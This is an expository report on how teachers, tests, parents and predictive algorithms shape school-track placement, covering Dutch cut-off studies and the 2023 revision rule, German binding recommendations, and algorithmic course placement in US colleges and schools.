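### Always High, Helpable and Always Low

The method comes from research by Imai and colleagues on whether an algorithm helps American judges decide whom to release before trial. The method sorts people by their potential outcomes, meaning what would happen to the same person under each possible decision. For a pupil, Y(1) is 1 if she would finish the higher track after being advised to enter it, and 0 otherwise. Y(0) is 1 if she would finish the higher track after lower advice, and 0 otherwise.

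- **Always High:** Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 1. She finishes the higher track whatever the advice, but lower advice costs her a change of track on the way.
- **Helpable:** Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0. She finishes the higher track only if her school advises it. These are the pupils whom de Ree and colleagues call "trapped in track".
- **Always Low:** Y(1) = 0 and Y(0) = 0. She finishes the lower track whatever the advice, and higher advice costs her a change of track.

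The remaining type of pupil would finish the higher track only after lower advice. Ichino and colleagues assume no such pupils exist. De Ree and colleagues allow for them, calling them "slow starters", but their estimates are consistent with there being none.

Let R be 1 if the final advice is for the higher track and 0 otherwise. The effect of the rule within a group J is

effect_J = (share of J with R = 1 at the cut-off) − (share of J with R = 1 one point below it)

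A large effect is good for the Always High and Helpable groups and bad for the Always Low group. Nobody can tell which group a particular child belongs to, because each child gets only one final recommendation. But researchers can still learn a good deal from the averages on either side of the cut-off.

Pupils at the cut-off graduated from a higher track 4.4 percentage points more often than pupils one point below. If the score affects diplomas only through the teacher's advice, these extra diplomas must belong to Helpable pupils whose advice went up because of their score. The share of pupils who received raised advice but did not finish the higher track was 5.1 points higher at the cut-off, and these are Always Low pupils. The share who finished the higher track without raised advice was 1.5 points lower at the cut-off, because teachers had raised the advice of some Always High pupils.

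Calculating the effect within each group from these figures requires the size of the groups. Almost nobody below the cut-off had raised advice, so the roughly 26 per cent of pupils there who finished the higher track did so without it. These are the Always High pupils. The other 74 per cent are Helpable or Always Low, and the data cannot separate them because nobody knows how a pupil with lower advice would have done with higher advice. Helpable pupils could make up 4 to 68 per cent of the total. Dividing 4.4 by 68 gives the smallest possible effect, just over 6 per cent.

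| Group | Pupils with higher advice because of their score, per 100 at the cut-off | The same pupils as a share of their group |
|---|---|---|
| Always High | 1.5 | About 6% |
| Helpable | 4.4 | At least 6%, at most 100% |
| Always Low | 5.1 | At least 7%, at most 90% |

The paper's summary reports the two minimums, a gain of at least 6 per cent in successful higher placements and the misplacement of at least 7 per cent of weaker pupils. These percentages refer to different groups of unknown size, so the difference between them is meaningless. The middle column, which is easier to interpret, shows that about 11 of every 100 pupils at a cut-off received higher advice because of their score. About four of them earned a higher diploma as a result, one or two avoided a detour, and five could not complete the higher track, so about half of the changes were right.

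De Ree and colleagues used the same rule, but their results, described above, are not directly comparable. They counted pupils who actually started in a higher track, and some pupils with raised advice never got a matching place. They also checked each pupil's track after four years, when the pupil could still leave it before the exams.

### What the estimates depend on

The most questionable assumption is that a score matters only through the teacher's advice. A pupil who reaches the cut-off may gain confidence even if her teacher refuses to raise the advice, and her parents may use the score to press for a move later. Ichino and colleagues looked for such effects among pupils whose advice stayed the same. Those who had reached the cut-off finished a higher track more often, by about 2.5 percentage points for the pupils of 2015 and 1 point for those of 2016. This estimate assumes that, among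 pupils just below the cut-off with the same recorded characteristics, those whose teachers would have raised their advice at the cut-off had the same prospects as those whose teachers would not have.

Once the researchers allow for such a direct effect, the minimum for Helpable pupils falls from 6.5 to 3 per cent. The effect for Always High pupils rises to about 10 per cent, and the minimum for Always Low pupils barely changes. The researchers call their conclusions robust, and the signs of the effects do stay the same. But the most important benefit, the estimated number of pupils who earn a higher diploma because of the change in advice, falls by more than half, from 4.4 to 2 in every 100.

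The calculation also assumes that one child's advice does not affect another child's results. This is plausible when teachers raise the advice of one pupil in ten at the cut-off, but less plausible if a national rule moves many more pupils up at once and changes who is in each class.

### How bad is a failed attempt?

If about half of the changes are right and half are wrong, the value of the rule depends on how much each kind of error costs. Ichino and colleagues set the cost of advising a capable pupil too low at 1 and the cost of advising an Always Low pupil too high at w:

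total loss = (share advised too low) + w × (share advised too high)

They argue that w should be at most 1, because a pupil in too difficult a track has to change tracks and loses time, while a Helpable pupil kept in the lower track may earn less for life. Across all tracks, they found no significant evidence that allowing teachers to raise advice increased the total loss, even with w at 1. They conclude that only an unreasonably high value of w would justify banning teachers from raising advice.

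That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The null hypothesis of the statistical test is that the rule does no harm, so failing to reject it does not prove a benefit. The results also differ by track. For pupils first advised vmbo-basis, vmbo-gt and havo, the rule significantly increased the loss once w exceeded about 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 respectively. Those three groups make up almost 60 per cent of the pupils in the comparison. Someone who thinks a failed attempt is half as bad as a missed chance, which seems reasonable, should oppose raising the advice of pupils at the havo cut-off. The case for raising advice is stronger for pupils who already had advice for two adjacent levels and only needed to be moved towards the higher one.

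### Fair to whom?

The study also tests whether the rule treats children from different backgrounds alike. Under a definition called principal fairness, pupils in the same group, such as Helpable pupils, should have the same chance of higher advice whatever their origin, income or gender. In all three groups, teachers raised advice at the cut-off more often for immigrant pupils than for other pupils. In the vocational tracks, they also did so more often for children from households with below-median income. The difference between boys and girls was not significant.

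One point below the cut-off in the vocational tracks, richer children had more of the rare increases. Ichino and colleagues suspect pressure from parents.

The researchers count the results as a gain in fairness because other research has found that teachers underestimate immigrant and poorer children when they first give advice. The study cannot show whether that happened here, since it starts with pupils who already have the same advice. Under its own definition, unequal chances at the cut-off are unfair, and they may or may not offset an earlier unfairness. The extra increases also went to Always Low immigrant pupils, who then had to change track. To compare the groups, the researchers had to assume that teachers' decisions depend only on recorded characteristics, although teachers also see how a child behaves in class.

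### From "reconsider" to "revise"

The cut-off study covers years when a school could simply keep its advice despite a higher test result. Since 2023–24, the higher result has set the advice by default, and a teacher who disagrees must write down why a higher level would not be in the pupil's interest.

| | 2022–23 | 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils whose test result was above their preliminary advice | 34.1% | 31.8% |
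| Share of those pupils whose school raised the advice | 29.2% | 76.5% |
| Pupils with raised advice, as a share of all who took the test | 10.0% | 24.3% |
| School sites that raised nobody's advice | 2,559 | 703 |

These figures come from *Monitor schooladvies en doorstroomtoets 2023-2024*. Nearly half of the 703 sites had no eligible pupils. In 2024–25, about 28 per cent of pupils were eligible, and schools raised the advice of 71 per cent of them, according to the Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026), a letter from the education ministry to parliament. An earlier set of answers to parliament, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (Rooderkerk and Becking, 2025), describes the same change as a rise from one in three to about three in four.

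The new default is the obvious explanation for such a sudden jump. The test also moved to before the application week and had new scoring norms, but neither change seems likely to have more than doubled the rate by itself. Teachers with the same freedom to refuse can therefore behave very differently, depending on what happens when they do nothing.

Despite the jump, the share of pupils with final advice for havo or higher stayed the same, because teachers' preliminary advice fell that year to its level in the pandemic year of 2019–20. Some teachers may have given lower preliminary advice because they expected the test to correct it. Kolbe and van Onna (2024) had warned in *Doorstroom na een bijgesteld schooladvies* that teachers might respond to the new rule in this way. If so, part of the jump comes from schools restoring advice that they would previously have given in January.

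The shift was clearer within the vocational track. *Themarapportage Doorstroomtoets* (2024), published by the PO-Raad, the association of primary school boards, reports that the share of pupils with final advice for vmbo-basis alone fell from 5.6 to 3.1 per cent, while double advice became more common. Many of these changes were small. Almost all test results cover two levels, so a pupil with havo advice and a havo/vwo result counts as underestimated. Moving her advice to havo/vwo counts as a revision, just as a move from vmbo to vwo would.

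### Why were there so few revisions at the cut-off?

The 29 per cent for 2022–23 is higher than the 3.5 to 19.5 per cent in the cut-off study, although both describe the optional rule. One reason is that the national figure also includes children who scored well above the cut-off, whose teachers have a stronger reason to change the advice than teachers of children exactly at it.

The other reason is that the cut-off study covers the first years of the rule, when schools rarely used it. In a sample of 80,510 pupils, Kolbe and van Onna found that schools raised the advice for 3 per cent of eligible pupils who entered secondary school in 2015 and 36 per cent of those who entered in 2021.

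The sources still don't fully agree. For the 2015 entrants, the average over all eligible pupils is 3 per cent, although one would expect it to be higher than the rate at the cut-off, which is almost 10 per cent. For the 2021 entrants, the education agency's figure is 27 per cent instead of 36. The sources probably define eligibility or revision differently, so the upward trend is more reliable than any single percentage.

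### Who gained from the new rule

Every group that the education agency distinguishes received far more revisions in 2023–24 than the year before.

| Pupils | Eligible in 2023–24 | Advice raised, share of eligible, 2022–23 | Advice raised, share of eligible, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low socioeconomic status | 43% | 34% | 80% |
| Middle | 33% | 28% | 75% |
| High | 17% | 32% | 85% |
| No migration background | 31% | 25% | 73% |
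| Non-Western migration background | 36% | 41% | 86% |
| Girls | 33.5% | 29.3% | 77.4% |
| Boys | 30.0% | 29.1% | 75.6% |
| Schools in the least urban areas | 37% | 23% | 68% |
| Schools in the most urban areas | 27% | 42% | 88% |

Schools raised the advice of children of low socioeconomic status most often, for 35 per cent of all who took the test, compared with 14 per cent of those of high status. But among pupils eligible for a revision, the most advantaged became more likely than the least advantaged to have their advice raised. *Monitor schooladvies en doorstroomtoets 2023-2024* suggests that advantaged parents may ask for a revision sooner, or that schools may count on these children getting help at home. Schools' remaining freedom to refuse may therefore favour families who know how to argue. Even after revisions, about 25 per cent of the least advantaged children received final advice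 for havo or higher, compared with about 80 per cent of the most advantaged.

According to the ministry's letter, pupils with roots outside Europe receive preliminary advice below their test result more often than others, mainly because more of them have low socioeconomic status. The difference disappears among pupils in the same socioeconomic category.

The rule narrowed the gap between girls and boys only slightly. According to Rooderkerk and Becking, the number of girls with raised advice went from about 8,500 to 21,000, but the share of girls with final advice for havo or higher was still 2.9 percentage points below that of boys, compared with 3.3 points in the preliminary advice. Girls and boys had almost the same test results. Becking, then the state secretary for education, pointed out that some underestimated girls still get no revision, and that schools may also be advising some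 boys too high. A rule that only raises advice cannot correct advice that is too high, so it might leave a gap even if every school followed it fully.

### Later school careers

The first pupils to receive advice under the new rule sat the test in early 2024 and entered their third year of secondary school in autumn 2026. The earliest vocational diplomas will follow in 2028, so nobody yet knows whether the additional revisions led to more diplomas. The ministry reports that just over 70 per cent of third-year pupils are on the route their primary school advised and have not repeated a year, but those pupils received their advice under the old rule.

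Kolbe and van Onna used data on earlier pupils to estimate what might happen. In their sample, 40 per cent of pupils were eligible for higher advice, 11 per cent received it and 7 per cent started secondary school at the new level. Nearly 20 per cent of those who started at the new level had moved down by the third year. Among eligible pupils who started lower, about 3 per cent moved down and between 35 and 50 per cent moved up. Repeating a year was about equally common in all groups.

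The large number who moved up suggests that many had started too low. But the comparison is only descriptive, and part of the difference is automatic, because a child who starts at a higher level can move down more levels and up fewer. The success rate of four in five is higher than the cut-off study would suggest. Kolbe and van Onna included pupils who had scored far above their advice, and they counted only moves of a full level in the lower years. They work at Cito, which supplies one of the tests.

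Neither study shows how the new rule will turn out, because the rule applies to pupils whose teachers would previously have refused to revise their advice. If those teachers had good reasons, a larger share of revisions will fail than before. If they refused mostly out of habit or caution, the new revisions could do as well as the old ones. The cut-off study provides weak evidence that teachers were not good at picking out the children who were certain to succeed. In its main estimates, they raised the advice of about 6 per cent of Always High pupils and at least 7 per cent of Always Low pupils. The alternative estimates, which allow the score to have a direct effect, put the Always High figure at 10 per cent and are compatible with the opposite conclusion.

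Secondary schools may also adapt to the new rule. In 2024, slightly more pupils than before started below their advised level and slightly fewer started above it. The education agency thinks the schools may have taken the rule's effects into account. If so, they partly undid the revisions.

### Does it matter which test a school chooses?

A rule that makes schools follow the test unless they object gives the test's errors more weight. In its 2024 report, the PO-Raad found that one of the six approved tests gave a result above the teacher's advice more often than the others, so pupils who took it had a better chance of a revision. The association called this unacceptable but did not name the test, citing competition between the providers. It asked for less emphasis on compulsory revision and, if the tests could not be made comparable, a return to a single test. It also urged schools to decide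 in advance when they would use the exception for a pupil's interest.

Raw results differ widely between tests. *Voorlopig beeld doorstroomtoetsen 2026* (2026), published by CvTE, the board that sets the norms, shows that 36.5 per cent of pupils who took the paper version of Cito's test had a result of havo/vwo or vwo. The figure was 31 per cent for the paper version of IEP, its largest competitor, and 12.5 per cent for Route 8, a smaller digital test. As CvTE stresses, the providers serve different pupils, and Route 8 has a high proportion from special education, so these differences do not show that one test is easier. The gap between the two large paper tests narrowed from almost 10 percentage points in 2024 to 5.5 in 2026.

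The PO-Raad's comparison is more informative than the raw results because it pairs each child's test result with the teacher's advice. It could still mislead if the schools that chose a particular test also advised more cautiously. It would be better to give the same pupils two tests, or to track how pupils with the same result on different tests did later.

Schools have been moving towards Cito's test. It had 74,000 pupils in 2024 and 95,000 in 2026, more than half of the total, while Route 8 fell from about 21,000 to 8,000. Some schools may be looking for higher results, but they may equally prefer paper to screens, since the digital versions of both large tests lost pupils. Becking rejected the view that compulsory revision does more to create differences between schools than to make chances fairer, saying that schools now raise advice far more often in every group of pupils. The PO-Raad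 wanted a single national test by 2027, but Becking said the necessary law and test could not be ready before 2029.

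## What happens when families may refuse the advice?

Dutch parents have no right to a higher track than the school advises, but parents in many German states do. German children usually leave primary school at about ten, and the school recommends a track for each of them. In some states this recommendation is binding. Several states have changed their rule, so researchers can compare what families do with and without the freedom to refuse.

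The advice in these studies comes from teachers and schools, sometimes with a test, and never from AI. The results can still suggest which families would refuse an AI recommendation if allowed to. But parents might find a program's advice easier to dismiss than advice from a teacher who knows their child, or harder to argue with.

### Binding, free and binding again

Germany traditionally has three school tracks. The Hauptschule (basic) and Realschule (intermediate) mainly prepare pupils for vocational training, and the Gymnasium (academic) prepares them for university. Where the recommendation is binding, it sets only an upper limit, because parents may always choose a lower track. Some states offer an entrance test to children whose parents disagree with the advice, but few have got into a higher track that way. Bach (2021), in *Heterogeneous Responses to School Track Choice*, cites a pass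 rate of 6 per cent for Baden-Württemberg's test in 2008.

Six of the 16 states had binding recommendations in 2011. Baden-Württemberg abolished its own that November, after the Greens and Social Democrats unexpectedly won an election. The two parties wanted to relieve pressure on primary pupils and reduce social inequality. The first children with a free choice changed schools in 2012. Saxony-Anhalt also gave parents free choice in this period, while Bavaria, which borders Baden-Württemberg, kept its binding rule.

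The trend has since reversed. *Rethinking Tracking* (McNamara and Klein, 2025) lists Berlin, Baden-Württemberg and Saxony-Anhalt among the states that made the transition more binding again in 2024 and 2025. Berlin now judges a pupil's suitability for the Gymnasium by the sum of their marks in German, mathematics and the first foreign language. According to *Informationen zum Übergang von der Primarstufe in die Jahrgangsstufe 7* (Klötzer), a presentation by Berlin's education authority, the city first applied this rule in full to the 2026–27 intake.

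### Higher tracks and repeated years

Osikominu, Pfeifer and Strohmaier (2021), in *The Effects of Free Secondary School Track Choice*, compared 44 districts in Baden-Württemberg with 94 in Bavaria. For each Baden-Württemberg district they built a "synthetic" twin, a weighted average of a few Bavarian districts that had resembled it before the reform in school choices, income, unemployment and other respects. The effect of the reform in a given year is then

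effect = (outcome in the district) − (weighted average of the outcome in its Bavarian districts)

| Outcome | Level in 2011 | Effect in 2012, percentage points | Latest estimate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils entering the academic track | 40.4% | +3.2 | +2.5 (2016) |
| Pupils entering the intermediate track | 34.1% | +1.9 | −1.7 (2016) |
| Pupils entering the basic track | 24.2% | −7.0 | −16.1 (2016) |
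| Pupils repeating the first year of secondary school | 0.5% | +0.4 | +0.6 (2015) |

To test whether chance could explain these effects, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the reform had happened in each of five earlier years. The real effect on academic enrolment was larger than any of the effects estimated for those five years. The p-value was 0.083, the lowest the method could give with so few years to compare.

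After families gained the freedom to refuse the advice, the share of pupils with a basic recommendation who went to a basic school fell from over 90 per cent to under 50 within two years. But free choice probably doesn't account for the whole decline of the basic track. By 2016 its share of pupils had fallen by 16 percentage points, while the other two tracks together had gained less than one, so most of these pupils must have gone elsewhere, most likely to the comprehensive schools that the state began to open in 2012.

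The main evidence that parents chose badly is the increase in repeated years. The share of pupils repeating the first year rose by 85 per cent, which Osikominu and colleagues interpret as a sign that more children were in the wrong track. That was about 450 more children in a year group of 104,000. At least seven in every 100 pupils had avoided the basic track because of the reform, and even if all the extra repeaters came from this group, only about 6 per cent of it would have repeated the first year. However, this count leaves out children who moved down a track to repeat, and repetition in the second year also rose by 0.3 percentage points.

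Most of the increase came from the intermediate track. In the academic track, the estimated effect on first-year repetition was positive in 2012 and 2015, zero in 2013 and slightly negative in 2014. The new statewide rate, just over 1 per cent, was about the same as the 2011 rate in Bavaria, where teachers still decided. So a repetition rate at this level is not by itself evidence that parents are choosing the tracks.

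Later results strengthen the case against free choice. In *When Parents Get to Decide*, Osikominu, Pfeifer and Strohmaier (2025) added data on individual pupils. They found that parents of high social status disproportionately put their children in higher tracks than recommended, and that these children made worse progress as a result. They also report effects on graduation rates.

McNamara and Klein describe contrary results from Hungary. Most Hungarian pupils choose a track at 14, and a national system matches them to programmes. Pupils who barely got into the highest track scored 0.11 standard deviations higher in tests two years later than pupils who barely missed it. The gain was about as large for children from poor families and for children with weak earlier results. But the Hungarian pupils were four years older than the Germans, a school had judged them good enough to admit, and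 both groups followed a common academic curriculum. Ten-year-olds whose teachers advised against the academic track might do less well.

### Who refuses?

Parents with more education may refuse the advice more often, which would widen the gap between their children and others. Bach tested this with school records from Baden-Württemberg and with a national survey of about 25,000 fourth-graders in 2011 and again in 2016. The survey comparison covered ten states, two of which, Baden-Württemberg and Saxony-Anhalt, dropped binding advice between the two rounds. Bach classed children as having a high social background if at least one parent had the Abitur, the diploma of the academic track.

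| Change in the share choosing the academic track after advice became non-binding | A parent has the Abitur | Neither parent has it |
|---|---|---|
| The school had not recommended the academic track | +21.7 points | +8.2 points |
| The school had recommended it | No change | +12.2 points |

As expected, the top row shows that educated parents were much more willing to send a child to the Gymnasium against the school's advice. The difference remained when Bach compared children with the same test scores. If parents refuse wrong advice as often as right advice, free choice corrects teachers' mistakes more often for children who already have an advantage at home. Of 100 children wrongly advised to take a lower track, about 22 would enter the academic track because of the new freedom if a parent had the Abitur, but only eight if neither did.

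The bottom row is more surprising, because these families had always been allowed to choose the academic track, and many had chosen a lower one. In the quarter of districts with the fewest Abitur holders, 25 per cent of children with an academic recommendation went to another track in 2011, compared with 10 per cent in the quarter with the most. After the reform, the share in the districts with the fewest Abitur holders fell by 8 percentage points in the first year and by 12 percentage points by 2016, allowing for earlier trends.

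The two changes roughly cancelled each other out, so the overall gap in academic enrolment between the two groups did not grow, though it remained wide. According to 2023 figures quoted in a question in the Baden-Württemberg state parliament, about 18 per cent of children in families at risk of poverty move from primary school to the Gymnasium, compared with over 40 per cent in better-off families.

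Bach suggests that less educated parents were avoiding the intermediate track, which was filling up with pupils who would previously have gone to the basic one. If so, the effect should be weak in states that teach basic and intermediate pupils in the same schools. In those states, children of less educated parents followed academic advice only 4 points more often where advice was non-binding, a difference that could be due to chance. In states with three separate tracks, the difference was 17 points. This compares different states at one moment, so other differences between them might explain part of the gap. But Bach found a similar pattern within Baden-Württemberg, where the shift towards the academic track was smaller in three cities that already had comprehensive schools.

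The two teams disagree about inequality, although both use data from the same 44 districts. Osikominu and colleagues found that academic enrolment rose more in districts with higher household incomes, by about 0.2 points for every additional €1,000. Bach sorted districts by parents' education and found similar increases everywhere. Bach lists six earlier studies that followed rule changes over time, and only two of them, including Osikominu and colleagues', found a wider social gap. The evidence that educated families refuse low advice more often is therefore much stronger than the evidence that free choice increases inequality overall.

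### Does strict tracking raise achievement?

A binding recommendation also gives children and parents a reason to work for it. In *School Track Decisions and Teacher Recommendations*, Grewenig (2021) studied states that introduced or abolished binding advice and found that binding advice significantly improved achievement in the fourth year, just before the transition. The effect lasted into the ninth year, and Grewenig attributes it to more time spent on pupils' learning.

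ZEW's *Binding Teacher’s Recommendation for Secondary School Track Increases Pupils’ Achievement* summarises a study by two research institutes in Berlin and Mannheim that also found higher fourth-year achievement when recommendations were binding, but children enjoyed learning less and were more anxious about school and the future. A recommendation can thus change the achievement it is based on, and this effect is weaker when families may refuse the recommendation.

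Researchers also dispute whether strict tracking improves achievement after the transition. The sociologists Esser and Seuring argued in 2020 that pupils in states with strict tracking did better in the seventh year because their classes were more homogeneous. *No Evidence that Strict Educational Tracking Improves Student Performance through Classroom Homogeneity* (2021) reanalysed their data, which covered 13 states. For many classes, the data included too few pupils to measure homogeneity. Corrected calculations showed no meaningful link between homogeneity and achievement, even with the original measures.

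The reanalysis also found that pupils in the stricter states were already ahead in the fifth year, when tracking had only just begun. Better teaching in sorted classes cannot explain that early lead, but extra work in primary school could, and Grewenig's results make this plausible. In a 2024 paper, Esser still maintains that strict sorting raises achievement without strengthening the influence of social background, especially among weaker pupils. Both sides compare stricter and looser forms of early tracking, so neither can show whether children would learn more if schools did not separate them at ten.

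### Teacher, test and parents in Baden-Württemberg

Baden-Württemberg's current rule gives schools back part of a decision that had been left to parents. Kultusministerium Baden-Württemberg's *Übergang von der Grundschule in die weiterführenden Schularten* (2026) describes the procedure for children who move up in 2027. In November of the fourth year, all pupils except some with special needs take Kompass 4, a state-wide test in German and mathematics. Their teachers then agree on a recommendation based on marks and broader skills. Parents who want the Gymnasium need either the teachers' recommendation or a sufficient test result. If they have neither, the child can take an aptitude test at a Gymnasium, and its result is final. For the other tracks, the advice remains non-binding.

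Requiring only one of two approvals protects children from a single wrong rejection. Suppose teachers and the test each wrongly reject 20 of every 100 children who could complete the Gymnasium. If their mistakes are unrelated, both reject only four of these children. But if each also approves 20 of every 100 children who could not complete it, 36 of those children get at least one approval. The mistakes probably overlap, though, because a child who gets little help at home may have both low marks and a low test score. The rule then protects fewer children than the example suggests, and those it misses are likely to be the disadvantaged ones.

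tuenews' *Kompass 4”: Two criteria are enough for Gymnasium* describes a boy near Tübingen who always got an A or a B in mathematics but struggled with the test. Under the current rule, his teachers' recommendation would be enough. The result of the test also depends on where the ministry sets the threshold. In 2024 a pupil needed an average of 70 per cent and at least 60 in each subject. In 2025 the Kultusministerium Baden-Württemberg raised the average to 75 and lowered the minimum to 50. A child with 72 per cent in both subjects would have qualified in the first year but not the second, and a child with 95 and 55 only in the second. The ministry changed the thresholds because the mix of tasks had changed, so equal scores in the two years need not mean equal achievement.

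To contest the advice one last time, families must register their child for the aptitude test. The state offered it at 355 public Gymnasien in its first year, with few children at each, according to Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Mehrarbeit von Lehrkräften in Zusammenhang mit dem neuen Verfahren der verbindlicheren Grundschulempfehlung* (2025). Parents who know the procedure and expect their child to succeed seem more likely to register. In November 2026 the state parents' council complained in Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *Die Eltern sind komplett schlecht informiert* that parents were very badly informed about Kompass 4.

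The effect of the new rule will be hard to measure because the state returned to a nine-year Gymnasium at about the same time, which may attract families who found the eight-year version too demanding. The Statistisches Landesamt Baden-Württemberg (2026) says the effects of these and other simultaneous changes are a particular challenge for its forecasts of pupil numbers.

### Support for families in Italy

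Pupils in Italy choose an upper secondary school at about 14. Their teachers recommend a type of school, but families are free to choose another. Immigrant pupils still enter vocational schools more often than Italian pupils of similar ability, so the right to refuse the advice does not by itself give both groups the same school careers.

Michela Carlana, Eliana La Ferrara and Paolo Pinotti tested a different remedy in a randomised experiment that offered tutoring and career counselling to high-achieving immigrant pupils. Boys in the programme chose academic and technical schools about as often as comparable Italian boys. Girls' choices hardly changed, but they already resembled those of Italian girls. The boys also became more motivated, and teachers recommended more demanding schools to them. The experiment shows that support can change both the family's choice and the advice, but it does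 not show that families became more willing to refuse low advice. Bach cites this kind of mentoring as evidence that disadvantaged families' school choices can change even when the child's ability does not.

### Automatic enrolment in the United States

In some American states, parents must act if they want a high-scoring child to take the lower course. A 2018 North Carolina law requires schools that offer advanced mathematics to place pupils in it if they reach the highest level on the state test. A school may remove such a pupil only with a parent's written consent. Under a 2023 Texas law, districts automatically enrol pupils in advanced sixth-grade mathematics if their fifth-grade results are in the top 40 per cent, and parents may opt out.

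This is presumptive advice, in the terms used for the Dutch rules, but addressed to parents instead of teachers. If the family does nothing, the child takes the higher course. That could help children like those in Baden-Württemberg whose parents turned down an academic recommendation, if the parents did so more out of uncertainty than conviction. Parents with a strong reason to prefer the lower course can still choose it. However, some social groups may opt out more than others, and a school would have to record who opts out to detect this.

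Automatic enrolment does not help a capable child who scores below the threshold. Her parents still have to ask for the higher course, and the German evidence suggests that educated parents will do so more often. A school could reduce that difference by contacting every family whose child scored just below the threshold.

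## What happened when algorithms placed students or flagged them as at risk?

The advice in the Dutch and German studies came from teachers or from a test with fixed cut-offs. Some American schools and colleges have used models fitted to the records of earlier students, which is closer to what a newer AI system would do. These models either recommended a course or flagged students at risk of dropping out. The two most detailed experiments took place in colleges, where most students are adults. The evidence on children comes mostly from comparisons of pupils on either side of a cut-off.

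### Placing college students by predicted success

American community colleges offer two-year programmes and generally admit anyone who has finished high school. New students usually take a placement test. Those who score too low must start with a remedial course, which costs tuition but earns no credit towards a degree. *A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students* (Bergman, Kopko and Rodriguez, 2021) tested whether school records could improve these placements. The experiment covered 12,544 first-year students in New York State.

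The researchers built separate models for each college and subject, using earlier students who had gone straight into the college-level course. The basic equation was

chance of a C or better = b0 + b1 × (high school average) + b2 × (placement test score) + other terms

The equation's other terms included the years since the student left school and the type of diploma, but not race or gender. The researchers kept the equation simple because the colleges' software could not run anything much more complex. More elaborate models gave similar placements near the cut-offs.

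The placement test explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in who passed English and about 10 per cent in mathematics. High school grades typically explained another 10 per cent in each subject. The algorithm was therefore better than the test, but it left most of the variation unexplained.

Teaching staff at each college set the cut-offs, using spreadsheets from the researchers that showed how many students would enter the college-level course at each possible cut-off and how many of those would pass. In one invented example, the test puts 30 per cent of students in college-level mathematics, and half of them pass. If the college instead admits everyone with at least a 45 per cent predicted chance of passing, 40 per cent get in and 60 per cent of those pass. The pass rate exceeds 45 per cent because that is the lowest predicted chance among those admitted. Staff generally chose cut-offs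 that would keep pass rates the same, and so used the better predictions to admit more students.

Between 2016 and 2018, software randomly assigned each student to placement by the test alone or by the algorithm. Neither students nor instructors knew which method was used. The researchers could calculate both placements for every student, so they could identify the students whom the two methods would place differently.

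In English, the algorithm moved 49 per cent of students up to the college-level course and 6 per cent down to a remedial one. In mathematics, where staff had set stricter cut-offs, it moved 15 per cent up and 8 per cent down. First-term enrolment in college-level courses rose by 13.6 percentage points in English and 2.6 in mathematics. Students in the algorithm group earned about half a college credit more on average, and pass rates did not fall. Students whom only the algorithm would have admitted passed more often than those whom only the test would have admitted, by 12 percentage points in English and 10 in mathematics.

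Because the algorithm admitted students whom the colleges would previously have kept out, the experiment also showed how much it matters to have outcomes only for students the colleges chose to admit. A model fitted only to students the colleges had already admitted had nearly twice the prediction error in English, but almost the same error in mathematics. Schools therefore cannot assume that a model will be as accurate for the kinds of pupils they have previously kept out of the higher course.

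The algorithm mostly improved equity. Placement in college-level mathematics rose more for women than for men, and placement in college-level English rose more for Black students than for white students. Hispanic students also gained in mathematics, but less than white students did. Among students able to pass the college-level course, the test put several under-represented groups at a greater disadvantage than the algorithm did.

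According to Bergman and colleagues, about 81 per cent of the students whom the algorithm placed enrolled in the recommended course. Some of the others may have put off the subject or left college rather than rejected the advice. The software produced each placement as soon as the student finished the test, without a teacher reviewing it. The experiment therefore compares two automatic methods, and cannot show whether a teacher with the power to override the algorithm would have done better.

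### Students moved up and students moved down

Kopko and Daniels (2023), in *The Long-Term Effects of Multiple Measures Assessment at SUNY Community Colleges*, followed the students for nine terms, or four and a half years. They focused on students whom one method would place in the remedial course and the other in the college-level course. Students had been randomly assigned to a method, so whichever method gave the higher placement, some students began in the remedial course and similar students began in the college-level one.

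| Students on whom the methods disagreed | Completed the college-level course after remedial placement | Completed it after college-level placement |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, only the algorithm would admit them | 39% | 48% |
| Mathematics, only the test would admit them | 40% | 45% |
| English, only the algorithm would admit them | 46% | 55% |
| English, only the test would admit them | 39% | 45% |

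The last column suggests the algorithm predicted success better than the test, especially in English. But all four groups, including students the algorithm would have kept out, did better when they started in the college-level course. Kopko and Daniels conclude that access to college-level courses mattered more than accurate placement.

A model that predicts whether a student will pass a college-level course does not necessarily show whether she would benefit from starting there. Suppose a student has a 45 per cent chance of completing the course if she starts there, and a 40 per cent chance if she takes a remedial course first. A college that requires a 50 per cent chance would send her to the remedial course and make her less likely to complete the college-level one. Bergman and colleagues note that a model could instead predict the effect of each placement, but colleges do not seem to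 choose their placement systems this way.

The evidence that moving students down harmed them is weaker than the evidence that moving them up helped. In the first term, students whom the algorithm had moved down were 15 to 18 percentage points less likely to have completed the college-level course. By the ninth term the gap had narrowed to 5 to 6 points and was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Part of the gap arises because a remedial course adds a step before the college-level one. The comparison does not cover students whom both methods would have sent to remedial courses, who may have been much less prepared.

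Kopko and Daniels found no evidence that the algorithm changed the gaps in later results between racial, income or gender groups. Across all students, the gain in completing college-level English lasted nine terms, but the gain in mathematics disappeared after the first.

These results apply only loosely to a twelve-year-old choosing a track. A college course lasts a term and a student who fails can usually retake it, while a Dutch secondary track lasts four to six years. In the Dutch cut-off study, about half of the upward changes went to pupils who could not complete the higher track. A lower track also leads to its own diploma, whereas a remedial course mainly delays the course the student wanted. The experiment still gives schools a reason to ask how a pupil would do in each placement, instead of only whether she would succeed in the higher one.

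### A success score for school mathematics

In 2010, Wake County in North Carolina began using predicted success to place younger pupils in mathematics courses. *Getting to Algebra for All* describes how the district hired the software company SAS to build a model that used pupils' earlier test scores to estimate their chance of passing the state Algebra I exam. The district recommended accelerated mathematics for pupils with at least a 70 per cent chance, according to Brookings' *Does more rigorous middle school math coursework change students' college readiness*. Eligible pupils could start in sixth grade, at about age eleven.

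Under the threshold rule explained earlier, a cut-off of 70 per cent makes sense if advising too high is a little more than twice as bad as advising too low. The district had some reason for this caution, because other districts had tried to put everyone in algebra and many of their pupils were not ready for it.

*Early Math Coursework and College Readiness* (Dougherty, Goodman and colleagues, 2015) found that the score reduced the role of income and race in who entered the accelerated course, so schools must have followed it often enough to change who got in. They did not always follow it, so the researchers compared all pupils just above and just below the cut-off, as in the Dutch studies.

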